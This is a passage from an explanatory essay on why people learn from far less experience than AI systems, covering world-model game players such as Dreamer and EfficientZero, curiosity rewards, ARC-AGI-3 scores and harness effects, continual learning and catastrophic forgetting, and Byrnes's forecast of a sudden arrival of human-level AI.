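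The compute required also rises with the length of the task. 5.3 million rollouts come to 53 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, and 5.3 trillion at a million each. The larger total is nearly as many tokens as in Olmo 3's pretraining, and a model takes longer to write a token than to read one. A better model may need fewer rollouts, so compute need not rise this fast. But even a few hundred rollouts of a month-long project would be expensive, and Ord quotes Steve Newman's remark that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

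Written feedback ought to be most valuable on long projects, since a month's work produces many error messages, test results and complaints before anyone knows whether the project succeeded. The cause of a failure is also hardest to find on these projects, because the mistake may have happened weeks before its effects appeared. Each contest problem in Hübotter's experiments requires only a single program, so the experiments don't show whether a model could trace a failure back that far.

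## World models, curiosity and learning unfamiliar games

Written feedback helps a model learn more from each attempt. A learner can also need fewer attempts if it learns how its environment behaves and then practises in imagination. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on games, because a person and a program can play the same game for the same length of time under the same scoring rules. For Atari games, the usual human reference scores come from a professional tester who practised each game for about two hours, so a program given two hours of play has had about the same amount of practice.

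### Learning what actions do

A model-free learner learns which actions tend to bring a reward in each situation, but not what the actions do. A model-based learner builds a world model, which predicts the next situation and the reward from the current situation and an action. Suppose a commuter finds a bridge on her usual route closed. A model-free learner would know only that turning left at the bank had always worked, and might arrive late many times before another turn looked better. A model-based learner could remove the bridge from her mental map and plan a new route without driving it first.

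GRPO and the other policy-gradient methods for language models are model-free. So was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It imitated about 18 years of recorded human play, then played the equivalent of 13,300 years against versions of itself to reach Grandmaster, the top rank. The few people who reach that rank need only years.

### Practising in imagination

The best-known model-based learner is Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. DreamerV3, the 2023 version, starts with random weights and repeats this cycle:

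1. It learns a world model from recordings of its own play. One network compresses each image into a short code, and another predicts the next code and the next reward from the current code and the action. Gradient descent makes the predictions more accurate.
2. It practises inside the world model. Starting from a remembered moment, a network called the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the actor chooses again, for 15 steps. A value function estimates the reward beyond that point. Training then makes the actor favour the actions that turned out better than expected.
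3. It acts in the real game and stores the new images, actions and rewards.
4. It updates the world model with the new recordings, which correct its mistakes, and starts again.

DreamerV3 learns how a game works from real play, but its actor does most of its practice in imagined play. A typical update starts from about 1,000 remembered moments and imagines 15 steps from each, so the actor gets about 15,000 steps of practice without a new move in the real game. Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialised methods on more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations, a task that takes thousands of decisions with little reward along the way.

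In 2025 Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play the real game. Its world model learned from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, and the program then practised only inside that model. It still found diamonds when the researchers tested it in the real game, and it did better than earlier imitation programs that had used 100 times as much data. Even when the researchers supplied the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the world model learned most of what it would have learned about the effects of actions from the full set.

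Dreamer 4 is not yet good at the game, since it found diamonds in only about 0.7% of its hour-long attempts. It also learned from 2,500 hours of recordings, or about 156 waking days, and few new players need that long to find a diamond. Because it learns only from recordings, nothing corrects the world model's mistakes. For example, if lava is harmless in the model's simulation, the actor will learn to walk through it.

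World models are less useful for training language models to program, because running a program and its tests usually takes less computation than having a large network predict what would happen. They are most useful where real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous. Waymo and Tesla train their driving software partly in simulators they trained on video. Their software still needed far more driving than a teenager does, so a world model alone can't explain why people learn so efficiently.

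### Two hours of Atari

EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, uses its world model to plan as well as to learn. Before each move it picks a few candidate actions, looks ahead from each, and spends most of its search on the promising ones. It also reviews old recordings with its latest model, so it can still learn from a mistake in the first ten minutes an hour later.

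The researchers tested it on 26 Atari games with 100,000 actions each, or about two hours of play. They put the scores on a common scale:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

A program that does no better than random play scores 0, and one that equals the human tester scores 1. EfficientZero V2's median score was 1.29, and a few very high scores raised its mean to 2.43. So in a typical game, a network that started with random weights did better after two hours of play than a professional tester, who also had a lifetime of other experience.

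EfficientZero V2 did far worse than the human tester in games where rewards are rare or depend on a long plan. In Private Eye, where the player drives around a city looking for clues, the tester scored about 69,600 points and the program about 100, a normalised score of roughly 0.001. In the submarine game Seaquest, the program scored less than a twentieth as much as the tester. A person who has seen a detective film knows that clues matter before finding one, but the program has to find a reward by chance first, and a world model can't predict rewards that the learner has never seen.

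### Whether imagined games count

Byrnes objects to calling such programs sample-efficient in comparisons with people. His example is AlphaZero, which trained on about 40 million games against itself. If a later program learned the rules from only 100 real games and simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million games a very important fact about how such systems learn.

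Arithmetic supports him. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 630 million waking seconds in 30 years, so to imagine 40 million games in that time, they would have to finish one every 16 seconds and do nothing else. Another participant suggested that people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes found this implausible, and nobody offered a measurement.

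A robotics company has good reason to count only real attempts, because a real fall can break a robot, while simulating one takes only a little electricity. EfficientZero V2 needs very little real play because it replaces real practice with computation, but people can't be doing that on anything like AlphaZero's scale.

People may need less imagined practice because they plan in larger units. A player thinks of fetching the key and then opening the door, not of each button press. Dreamer's 15 imagined steps cover less than a second of Minecraft, and Dreamer relies on its value function to estimate all later rewards. Few programs have a world model that can switch between fine and coarse steps as a plan requires.

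### A player with theories about objects

Pedro Tsividis and colleagues (2021) built a game-playing system that starts with the human-like assumptions that a game contains kinds of objects, that each kind moves in its own way, that something may happen when two objects touch, and that meeting some condition wins the game. A theory of a game is a short program that fills in these details. After each event, the system gives more weight to the theories that predicted it. It explores by bringing together objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, and plans by simulating the game with its best theory.

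If the theory-based player touches a yellow square and the square disappears, it can conclude from this one event that all yellow squares probably disappear when touched. A network that starts from raw images would first have to learn that the screen contains squares. On 90 Atari-style games, the theory-based player learned about as quickly as people did, usually within minutes.

This is strong evidence that the right assumptions can make ordinary learning methods learn as quickly as people do. But the researchers gave the program a list of objects, so it didn't have to find them in an image. They also wrote the games in the same language as the program's theories, which meant the true rules were always among the theories it could consider. Sutton's essay gives reason to doubt that such hand-built assumptions would work for less tidy problems.

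A language model can avoid part of this difficulty by writing its theories in an ordinary programming language, with assumptions about objects that it picked up in pretraining. This is a kind of program induction, in which the learner infers a program that reproduces how an unknown environment behaves. *Schema* (2026) tests it on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games released that year. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind those games, awarded its first milestone prize for open-source players to The Duck. This small language model turns the state of the game into Python variables, runs some code, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats.

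### Rewards for exploring

Another remedy for rare rewards is an intrinsic reward, which the learner generates for itself when it finds something new. DeepMind's Never Give Up (2020), by Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, uses the total

reward = points from the game + β × novelty

where β sets how curious the player is. Novelty is the product of two numbers. One depends on the current attempt and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the player has been in a similar situation since the attempt began. The first visit to a room is worth 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This number resets with each attempt, so the player is willing to cross familiar rooms again to reach new ones. The other number depends on the whole of training, and multiplies the reward by up to 5 for situations that the player has rarely seen in any attempt.

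A simple novelty reward can keep a player in front of a flickering screen that never shows the same picture twice. Never Give Up avoids this by comparing situations only on features that help predict which action the player just took. The player's actions don't affect the flicker, so the player gets no novelty reward for watching it.

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) added a controller that learns when to favor curiosity and when to favor points. It was the first program to beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player who moves at random almost never finds a reward. Curiosity made such games possible to learn, but the learning was still slow. Agent57 trained on tens of billions of frames for each game, and even 10 billion frames at 60 a second is more than five years of continuous play.

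### Marblestone's hypothesis about evolution

Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research and once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks evolution may have given people a rich set of such signals. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Patel of his "personal hunch" that AI researchers have neglected the brain's loss and reward functions. A language model in pretraining has one simple loss, but Marblestone suspects the brain has many, and that evolution arranged for them to switch on in different areas at different stages of development, so that together they would act as a curriculum.

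Any such theory has to explain how genes can attach rewards to things that never arose during human evolution, such as embarrassing yourself on a podcast. Marblestone takes his answer from Byrnes, who distinguishes a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, from a Steering Subsystem of older brain areas with built-in responses. When something small and dark scuttles towards you, the Steering Subsystem detects it with its own crude vision and makes you flinch, which counts as a bad outcome. Part of the Learning Subsystem then learns to predict the flinch a moment in advance. It can base the prediction on anything you know, including the concept of a spider, so a simple inherited rule comes to cover a huge range of situations. For example, if someone later tells you there is a spider on your back, it predicts a flinch even though you have never flinched at that sentence before.

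Rules of this kind would fit easily into the genome, but nobody has shown that they account for much of the human advantage. Patel wondered whether the difference lies instead in how the brain represents sights, sounds and words, which might let it connect ideas that a model represents separately. Marblestone agreed that this was possible, and said the questions are hard to separate until neuroscientists know the brain's learning rule and how its areas connect.

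Byrnes seems to attribute most of the gap to an undiscovered form of model-based learning, not to the rewards. Curiosity is the reward with the best evidence from machines, but even with it Agent57 needed years of play. Inherited rewards better explain why people want to learn than how they learn so fast. Curiosity and the wish to impress others may keep a student working at Python, but evolution could not have prepared a signal for a misplaced bracket. Even if Marblestone is right, AI developers would still have to find suitable rewards. A useful experiment would train the same network on the same experience with and without a set of human-like rewards.

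### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), by Chollet and his colleagues, is the best current comparison of how people and machines learn new games. It describes 135 puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. Solving a game relies on basic expectations, such as that objects persist and collide. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys, so players lack some of the clues that Dubey's players relied on. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine earlier discoveries. The games wait for the player to move, so quick reactions don't help.

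The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level, a program scores 25% if it takes 20 actions and 1% if it takes 100. A program that beats people gets only a little extra credit, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate its result. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. The foundation also stops a program that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

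The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept the games that at least two of them finished, so its claim that people can solve every game does not mean that everyone can. The human figure for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it, which leaves out people who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

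### From 0.5% to 100%

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Software between model and game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's own features |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
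| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

All of these scores come from games the foundation doesn't publish. The March figure has been revised. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* originally reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Either way, the models could hardly play. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, but did so as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7%.

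The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-6 at 99.95%. Since that matches the score with OpenAI's own features, the other November scores are probably not comparable with the standard ones. The standard test has also changed slightly. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, its revised prompt includes an explicit invitation to carry notes from one turn to the next. Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5%, so the revised wording was not enough to make it good at the games.

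### What the harness contributed

The harness, the software that connects a model to a game, determines what the model can remember. In July, OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving the model with only its past moves and some short notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part as well. When OpenAI had the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

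According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up keeps comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to use the standard set-up for ranking models, but OpenAI's version seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember their plan between key presses. OpenAI's settings also give the model no advice about how to play.

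The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. A harness like this contains some of its designers' understanding of the games, so the score doesn't measure the model's learning alone.

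Memory mattered more than long deliberation for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% with maximum effort on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score still rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, a very large improvement for two months.

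### What the model did with its turns

With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that people would still use fewer actions even after machines could solve the games, because machines would need to explore much more. Instead, the best models generally played about as efficiently as people, or better, once they understood the rules.

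Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. Tsividis's player also built and tested an explicit theory, but Astra did not need to be given a special language for describing games.

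The score counts only the moves a model makes, and the model can consider thousands of possible moves before each one, so Byrnes's objection about imagined games applies here too. The maximum-effort run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before small bonuses. The result shows that a machine can learn from very little interaction with a new game, but not that it does so with little computing.

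### What pretraining contributed

Astra also began with enormous prior knowledge, including what it had learned about puzzles, geometry and programming. The testers had decades of experience too, but had read far less text. A small network won a 2025 trial on three hidden games with a score of 12.58%. It learned during play which actions were likely to change the picture, a simple form of curiosity. *ARC-AGI-3* describes it as exploring widely to try to hit on a winning combination.

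Pretraining on a vast amount of text is not enough alone to do well on the new games. Opus 4.6 had such pretraining and scored 0.50% in March. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 96.5% of the original ARC puzzles but scored 2.55% on the new games. Later training must have made much of the difference for the best models, but their developers haven't explained how. The models may have practised on many similar games. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering although the prompt didn't include it. The foundation tried to prevent a repeat by making the hidden games unlike the public ones, but outsiders can't check what the models practised on.

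Part of the early human lead may also have come from vision and spatial reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of grids. Google's Gemini averaged 29 steps a level and people averaged 47, though the medians were 24 and 23. The comparison covered only five games, and the text versions could not match the originals exactly. *ARC-AGI-3* argues instead that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 played one game almost perfectly from the same grids when given the right harness. That result rules out perception as the obstacle only in that game.

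By the end of 2026, at least one model could learn new games with as little play as people, and had done better than a typical successful player on nearly every level of dozens of unfamiliar games. This counts as sample efficiency, but it does not show that the model could have acquired its prior knowledge from a human amount of experience. The games are also short, have fixed rules and involve no chance, so a player who has found the rules can rely on them completely. Astra kept what it learned about each game only in its notes and working memory, not in its weights.

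## Memory and learning after training ends

Notes worked well for GPT-6 Astra because each game was short and its rules never changed. A job lasts months, and much of what a worker learns is hard to write down. Suppose a podcast company takes on a human video editor and an AI agent on the same day, both already competent at cutting interviews. By her sixth month, the human editor knows which of the host's digressions the audience enjoys and which cuts the host will regret. The agent's weights have not changed, so anything it has learned about the show must be stored outside them.

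Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing earlier ones. Developers have several ways to pursue this result or to manage without it.

| | Where a lesson about the show goes | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long context | The model's input | It disappears when the session ends or the input fills up |
| Notes in files | Text that the agent rereads | The agent keeps only what it can put into words and find again |
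| Periodic retraining | The weights of the next version | It arrives late, if the developer includes it at all |
| Learning in the weights | The agent's own weights, during the job | It can damage older skills |

At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of work (125 eight-hour days) comes to 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens, not counting video. That is more than the longest inputs models accept, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) puts at one to two million tokens.

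Periodic retraining avoids this limit but is slower. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* describes the usual procedure, in which a schedule or a drop in accuracy triggers a training run, and the new version must pass tests before replacing the old one. A series of models, treated as one learner, does learn from experience, because developers study complaints about one version and correct the next. But the podcast company may wait months for the next version, which will probably contain nothing about its host.

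### Why new training can erase old skills

Continuing to train the agent while it works is the obvious solution, but it risks erasing what the agent has already learned. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this with a small network that they taught to add one to other numbers, then to add two. After a single pass through the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

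It happens because many skills share the same weights. Suppose the agent decides whether to cut a long pause by adding a weight for pauses in general to a weight for the particular show. A total of 1 means "cut" and 0 means "keep". It should cut pauses from interviews, but keep them in a comedy show, where they make the jokes work. If it learns about interviews first and comedy afterwards, gradient descent changes the weights like this:

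| Training so far | Pause weight | Interview weight | Comedy weight | Interview total (should be 1) | Comedy total (should be 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Then comedy only | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Then both in turn, many times | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |

Training on comedy lowered the pause weight, which reduced the agent's confidence about interviews. When thousands of lessons change millions of shared weights, the damage can destroy a skill. The last row shows that the same network could hold both lessons when it was trained on them mixed together.

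### Fast and slow memory

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by having two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes as patterns of activity that overlap very little, so a new memory disturbs few old ones. The neocortex learns slowly and picks out what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later replays its episodes, partly during sleep, so the neocortex receives new experience mixed with old.

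The theory fits what happens to many people with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of events but keep much of what they learned long before. McClelland and colleagues also tested the idea on an artificial network that knew some facts about animals and plants. When they taught it only about penguins, its knowledge of other animals got worse. It learned more slowly when they mixed the penguin with familiar examples, but this did little damage to what it already knew.

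On this theory, the human editor can remember Tuesday's argument about a cut after hearing it once. Over months, many such episodes contribute to a feel for the show that she may not be able to explain.

Replay is now a standard technique in machine learning, and engineers invented it before neuroscientists explained why it might matter for a lifetime of learning. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin published a method called experience replay, which stores a reinforcement learning agent's experiences and trains on them repeatedly. He thought it wasteful to use each experience only once. DeepMind's Atari program of 2015 kept its most recent million frames and trained on random samples of them, which also stopped long runs of nearly identical frames from dominating its training. Its developers called the method biologically inspired, although Lin's work came before the 1995 theory.

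Replay becomes expensive as old experiences pile up. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes two alternatives, which are to add new capacity for new skills and to limit changes to important weights. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, does the latter by minimising

loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. If the comedy training had protected the pause weight this way, the comedy weight would have done more of the adjusting.

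### Which problems remain

In his May 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that researchers spent too long on forgetting and mostly studied small networks trained from scratch on a series of unrelated tasks. Large pretrained models forget less, partly because a wider network's updates for different tasks overlap less. Language models go through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in turn, which would fail if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. Even when performance on an old task drops, the knowledge often survives, and retraining the output layers can recover it.

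He takes a similar view of loss of plasticity, in which early training makes a network worse at learning later. Common techniques such as weight decay reduce it considerably, and it may come partly from the abrupt switches between tasks in these experiments.

Transformer, by contrast, describes forgetting as just as inevitable in modern language models as in the early networks, and cites some evidence that larger models may forget more. The two accounts partly describe different conditions. Developers mix their training data and limit how much each update changes a model, but an agent that trained only on yesterday's edits would have neither protection.

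Lampinen considers transfer the harder problem. Someone who has learned hundreds of mathematical ideas picks up the next one faster, and may also understand the earlier ones better. Likewise, the human editor's work on interviews should help her cut a trailer. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet he thinks they still learn a new field less efficiently and reliably than this experience should allow. They can often learn a task from their input, but there is no general method for carrying that learning beyond the conversation.

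### Facts that a model has learned but can't use

People and other animals can learn things before they have any use for them, which psychologists call latent learning. Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty ignore the food and water in a maze, but run straight to the right place once they become hungry or thirsty. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that AI systems mostly lack this ability, which is one reason they transfer knowledge poorly.

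Researchers trained a network on 4,096 invented codes, each replacing 40 symbols with others. Some training documents gave a code's definition, some gave a message and its encoded version, and some gave both. For certain codes, the researchers left some symbols out of every message, so those symbols appeared only in the definition. The trained network could recite the definition, and it could encode the missing symbols if the definition was in its input, but it scored close to zero when it had to rely on the definition it had memorized.

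The same thing happened with relationships between invented entities. A network that learns "Plato taught Aristotle" may correctly answer who Plato taught but fail to answer who taught Aristotle. It can answer the second question when the original sentence is in its input.

Lampinen and colleagues then placed a relevant training document in the input, along with some irrelevant ones, and the network did very well on both tests. Irrelevant documents alone made little difference, so the gain didn't come merely from more text. The network also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. Without training documents that required it to use information from earlier in the same text, it scored only about 12% on the reversed relationships and 6% on the codes, even with the relevant document in its input.

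Retrieval helped less on more realistic tasks. In simulated mazes, it significantly improved agents' ability to reach objects they had passed but never had as a goal, though they were still much better at reaching familiar goals. The gains were also small on a test with more natural sentences.

In all these experiments the researchers chose the right document for the model, and finding that document is often the hardest part. Suppose a guest mentions in March that she once trained as a pilot, and in August the host wants a clip for a show about fear. The human editor may remember her story of her first solo flight. The agent has the transcript, but searching for "fear" may not find it. Even so, the results suggest that fast memory, besides protecting old knowledge, can store whole episodes and so preserve details that nobody knew would be useful later.

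### Whether notes are enough

Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". After perhaps a hundred hours of building AI tools for his show, he rated the models 5 out of 10 at simple tasks such as choosing clips, and he had no way to coach them as he coaches his editors. He compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong, which would never get a beginner to play Charlie Parker, however good the notes. His AI coding tool would also often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it.

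Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks AI judges its own work less reliably than people do and learns less from each update, but he regards these as differences of degree. He also thinks ordinary fine-tuning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks if a company offered it in a convenient form.

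Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that most of AI's economic value depends on continual learning. He told Patel in February 2026 that broad training and learning from the input might be enough. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read it straight away. A video-editing agent could similarly study past episodes, edit histories and audience reactions, and question the staff. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as a written memory. An edit history shows what someone cut, but seldom why. Amodei's approach should therefore work best in jobs that leave good records, or where colleagues can explain what the records omit.

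*Learning on the Job* (2026) offers some evidence on agents that keep their weights fixed and store lessons from feedback. In a run of 24 tasks with four attempts at each, stored lessons clearly helped the weaker model, Mistral Large, which succeeded in 2 of 96 attempts without them and 22 with them. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 successes to 19. Neither model became dependable. Even with the lessons, Mistral Large failed every attempt at 11 of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed every attempt at 15.

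Byrnes makes a more fundamental argument against relying on the input. He imagines a model that learns to imitate a game-playing program while that program improves over a million training steps. The program improves by changing its weights, and each change builds on earlier ones. Once the imitator's own training stops, its weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activity. Byrnes thinks no practical model can do this. The imitator might copy how the program plays at each stage it saw, but it wouldn't keep improving as the program would.

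Byrnes imagines training a language model on text that contains no trace of linear algebra, then putting several textbooks on the subject in its input. He predicts that the model couldn't solve difficult new problems or extend the subject, because each idea depends on others that it hasn't learned. A person would spend weeks on the books, and her brain would change as she read, so later chapters would make sense.

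Critics reply that a model can also work in stages. Each token passes through a limited number of layers, but the model can write an explanation, read it back and build on it, with no fixed limit on the number of steps. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations suited to how it reads. Byrnes answers that such notes only give the model more text to read, because it must still use fixed weights to make sense of the new concepts each time it produces a token.

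Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. One critic cited a study in which an imitator seemed to outdo the program it had learned from, but conceded that the imitator's training data may have included the program's later, better play. Byrnes suggests a cleaner test: stop the training record while the program is still improving, and check whether the imitator goes on to surpass everything in the record.

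His argument applies more strongly to someone founding a new science than to our agent, since a podcast's editing style is mostly a new combination of familiar ideas. It also doesn't rule out training that changes the weights. Byrnes expects someone to eventually invent true continual learning, using code that explicitly updates the weights, and some of his critics think that regular fine-tuning on a model's own work might be enough.

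### Writing experience into the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to limit the damage from new training. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights W, the model uses W + BA, where B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together, B and A have about 65,000 trainable numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. The podcast company could have its own B and A while sharing W with every other customer.

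In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study material. The model read a passage, wrote out its implications, trained on them using LoRA, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning favoured the kinds of material that led to better answers. The model got 32.7% of questions right before this training, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training with its improved study material. The small gain from the passage alone fits the findings on latent learning. When the researchers made many updates in succession, the model got worse at questions about earlier passages.

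Jessy Lin and colleagues reduced this kind of forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model contains a large table of memory entries and looks up only a few for each token. Training on new facts changes only the entries that are looked up much more often for those facts than for ordinary text. For the same amount of new knowledge, the model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89% when training updated all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with the memory table. The 89% and 71% drops also show that a pretrained model can still forget severely when it trains only on new facts.

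*Delta N-gram* (2026) takes a similar approach but leaves the original memory table unchanged and writes new information into a separate patch. The model reads the sum of the two, so removing the patch restores the original. A small network computes what to write as the text arrives, and nobody has to label the text or divide it into tasks.

Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when the input is surprising. Its successor, Hope, has parts that change at different speeds, much as the 1995 theory separates fast learning from slow learning. According to IBM, Hope predicted text better than a standard model and was more accurate on reasoning tests. The magazine Transformer reported that Hope's developers tested only versions with 0.76 to 1.3 billion weights and didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook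 on continual learning, told Transformer that such methods were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tests continual learning on a narrower, practical task, using Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and there was too much sensor data to keep it all. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. The result is useful and the period realistic, but predicting when a machine needs maintenance is a single, well-defined task. The language-model experiments mainly tested recall of facts and prediction of text, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could learn a host's taste. Patel expects laboratories to release partial solutions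 that improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

If an agent's weights change while it works, the tests its developer ran before release were run on a different model. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid. Users could also teach a model bad behaviour, deliberately or by accident. Gabe Goodhart of IBM adds that a model that learned separately from each customer could behave differently for each one, which raises security and consistency problems.

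*In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies this loss of certification, not the price of computing, as the main drawback of learning during use. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one set of weights. Developers often round weights to save space, and the method confines each change to the range that rounds to the same stored value, so the released file stays unchanged while the model learns. This makes it easy to confirm which model a company started from, but a model that has learned something must behave differently in some situations, and the old tests didn't cover those changes.

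Amodei has suggested that one way to make AI systems safe might be to leave out continual learning. A less drastic option is to collect the agent's experience, train a new version every week and test it before use, which keeps the checks that Snowflake describes. The podcast company's agent would learn a few days late, but the company could return to last week's version if the new one made bad cuts. Separate additions to the model for each customer would limit how far a mistake could spread, but each would need its own tests. The human editor also changes every week and nobody retests her, but her bad habits affect only the shows she works on, while a bad lesson in shared weights could affect every customer at once.

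## What the human advantage implies for AI forecasts

Nobody has built an agent that learns a job the way a new employee does, and forecasters disagree about what this implies. Steven Byrnes thinks a much better learning algorithm remains to be discovered, and that human-level AI could then arrive suddenly and run on a handful of chips. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks such AI is a long way off because nobody knows how to close the gap. The essay Byrnes answered in the discussion about driving rejects both conclusions. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to take over common tasks first, and more unusual work only after the learning problem is solved.

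### Byrnes: a sudden arrival on cheap hardware

Byrnes's argument has six steps:

1. People can found a large company or invent a new science, and no AI system can do this without human help.
2. A more powerful learning algorithm than today's therefore exists, mainly in the cortex.
3. The algorithm is fairly simple, because the genome is small and the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units.
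4. Language models don't have this algorithm, and making them bigger won't supply it.
5. The algorithm needs little computing power, because one gaming graphics card can match the brain's rate of calculation.
6. Once someone finds it, AI will pass human level quickly and on cheap hardware.

He guesses that the new approach will take at most two years to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025 he thought this would probably happen in 5 to 25 years.

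Human sample efficiency supports the claim that a better algorithm exists, but Byrnes says he expects cheap hardware to be enough for AGI mainly because of estimates of how much the brain stores and computes. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a gaming graphics card. He also estimates that the brain does no more than about 10^14 operations a second, close to what the card can do.

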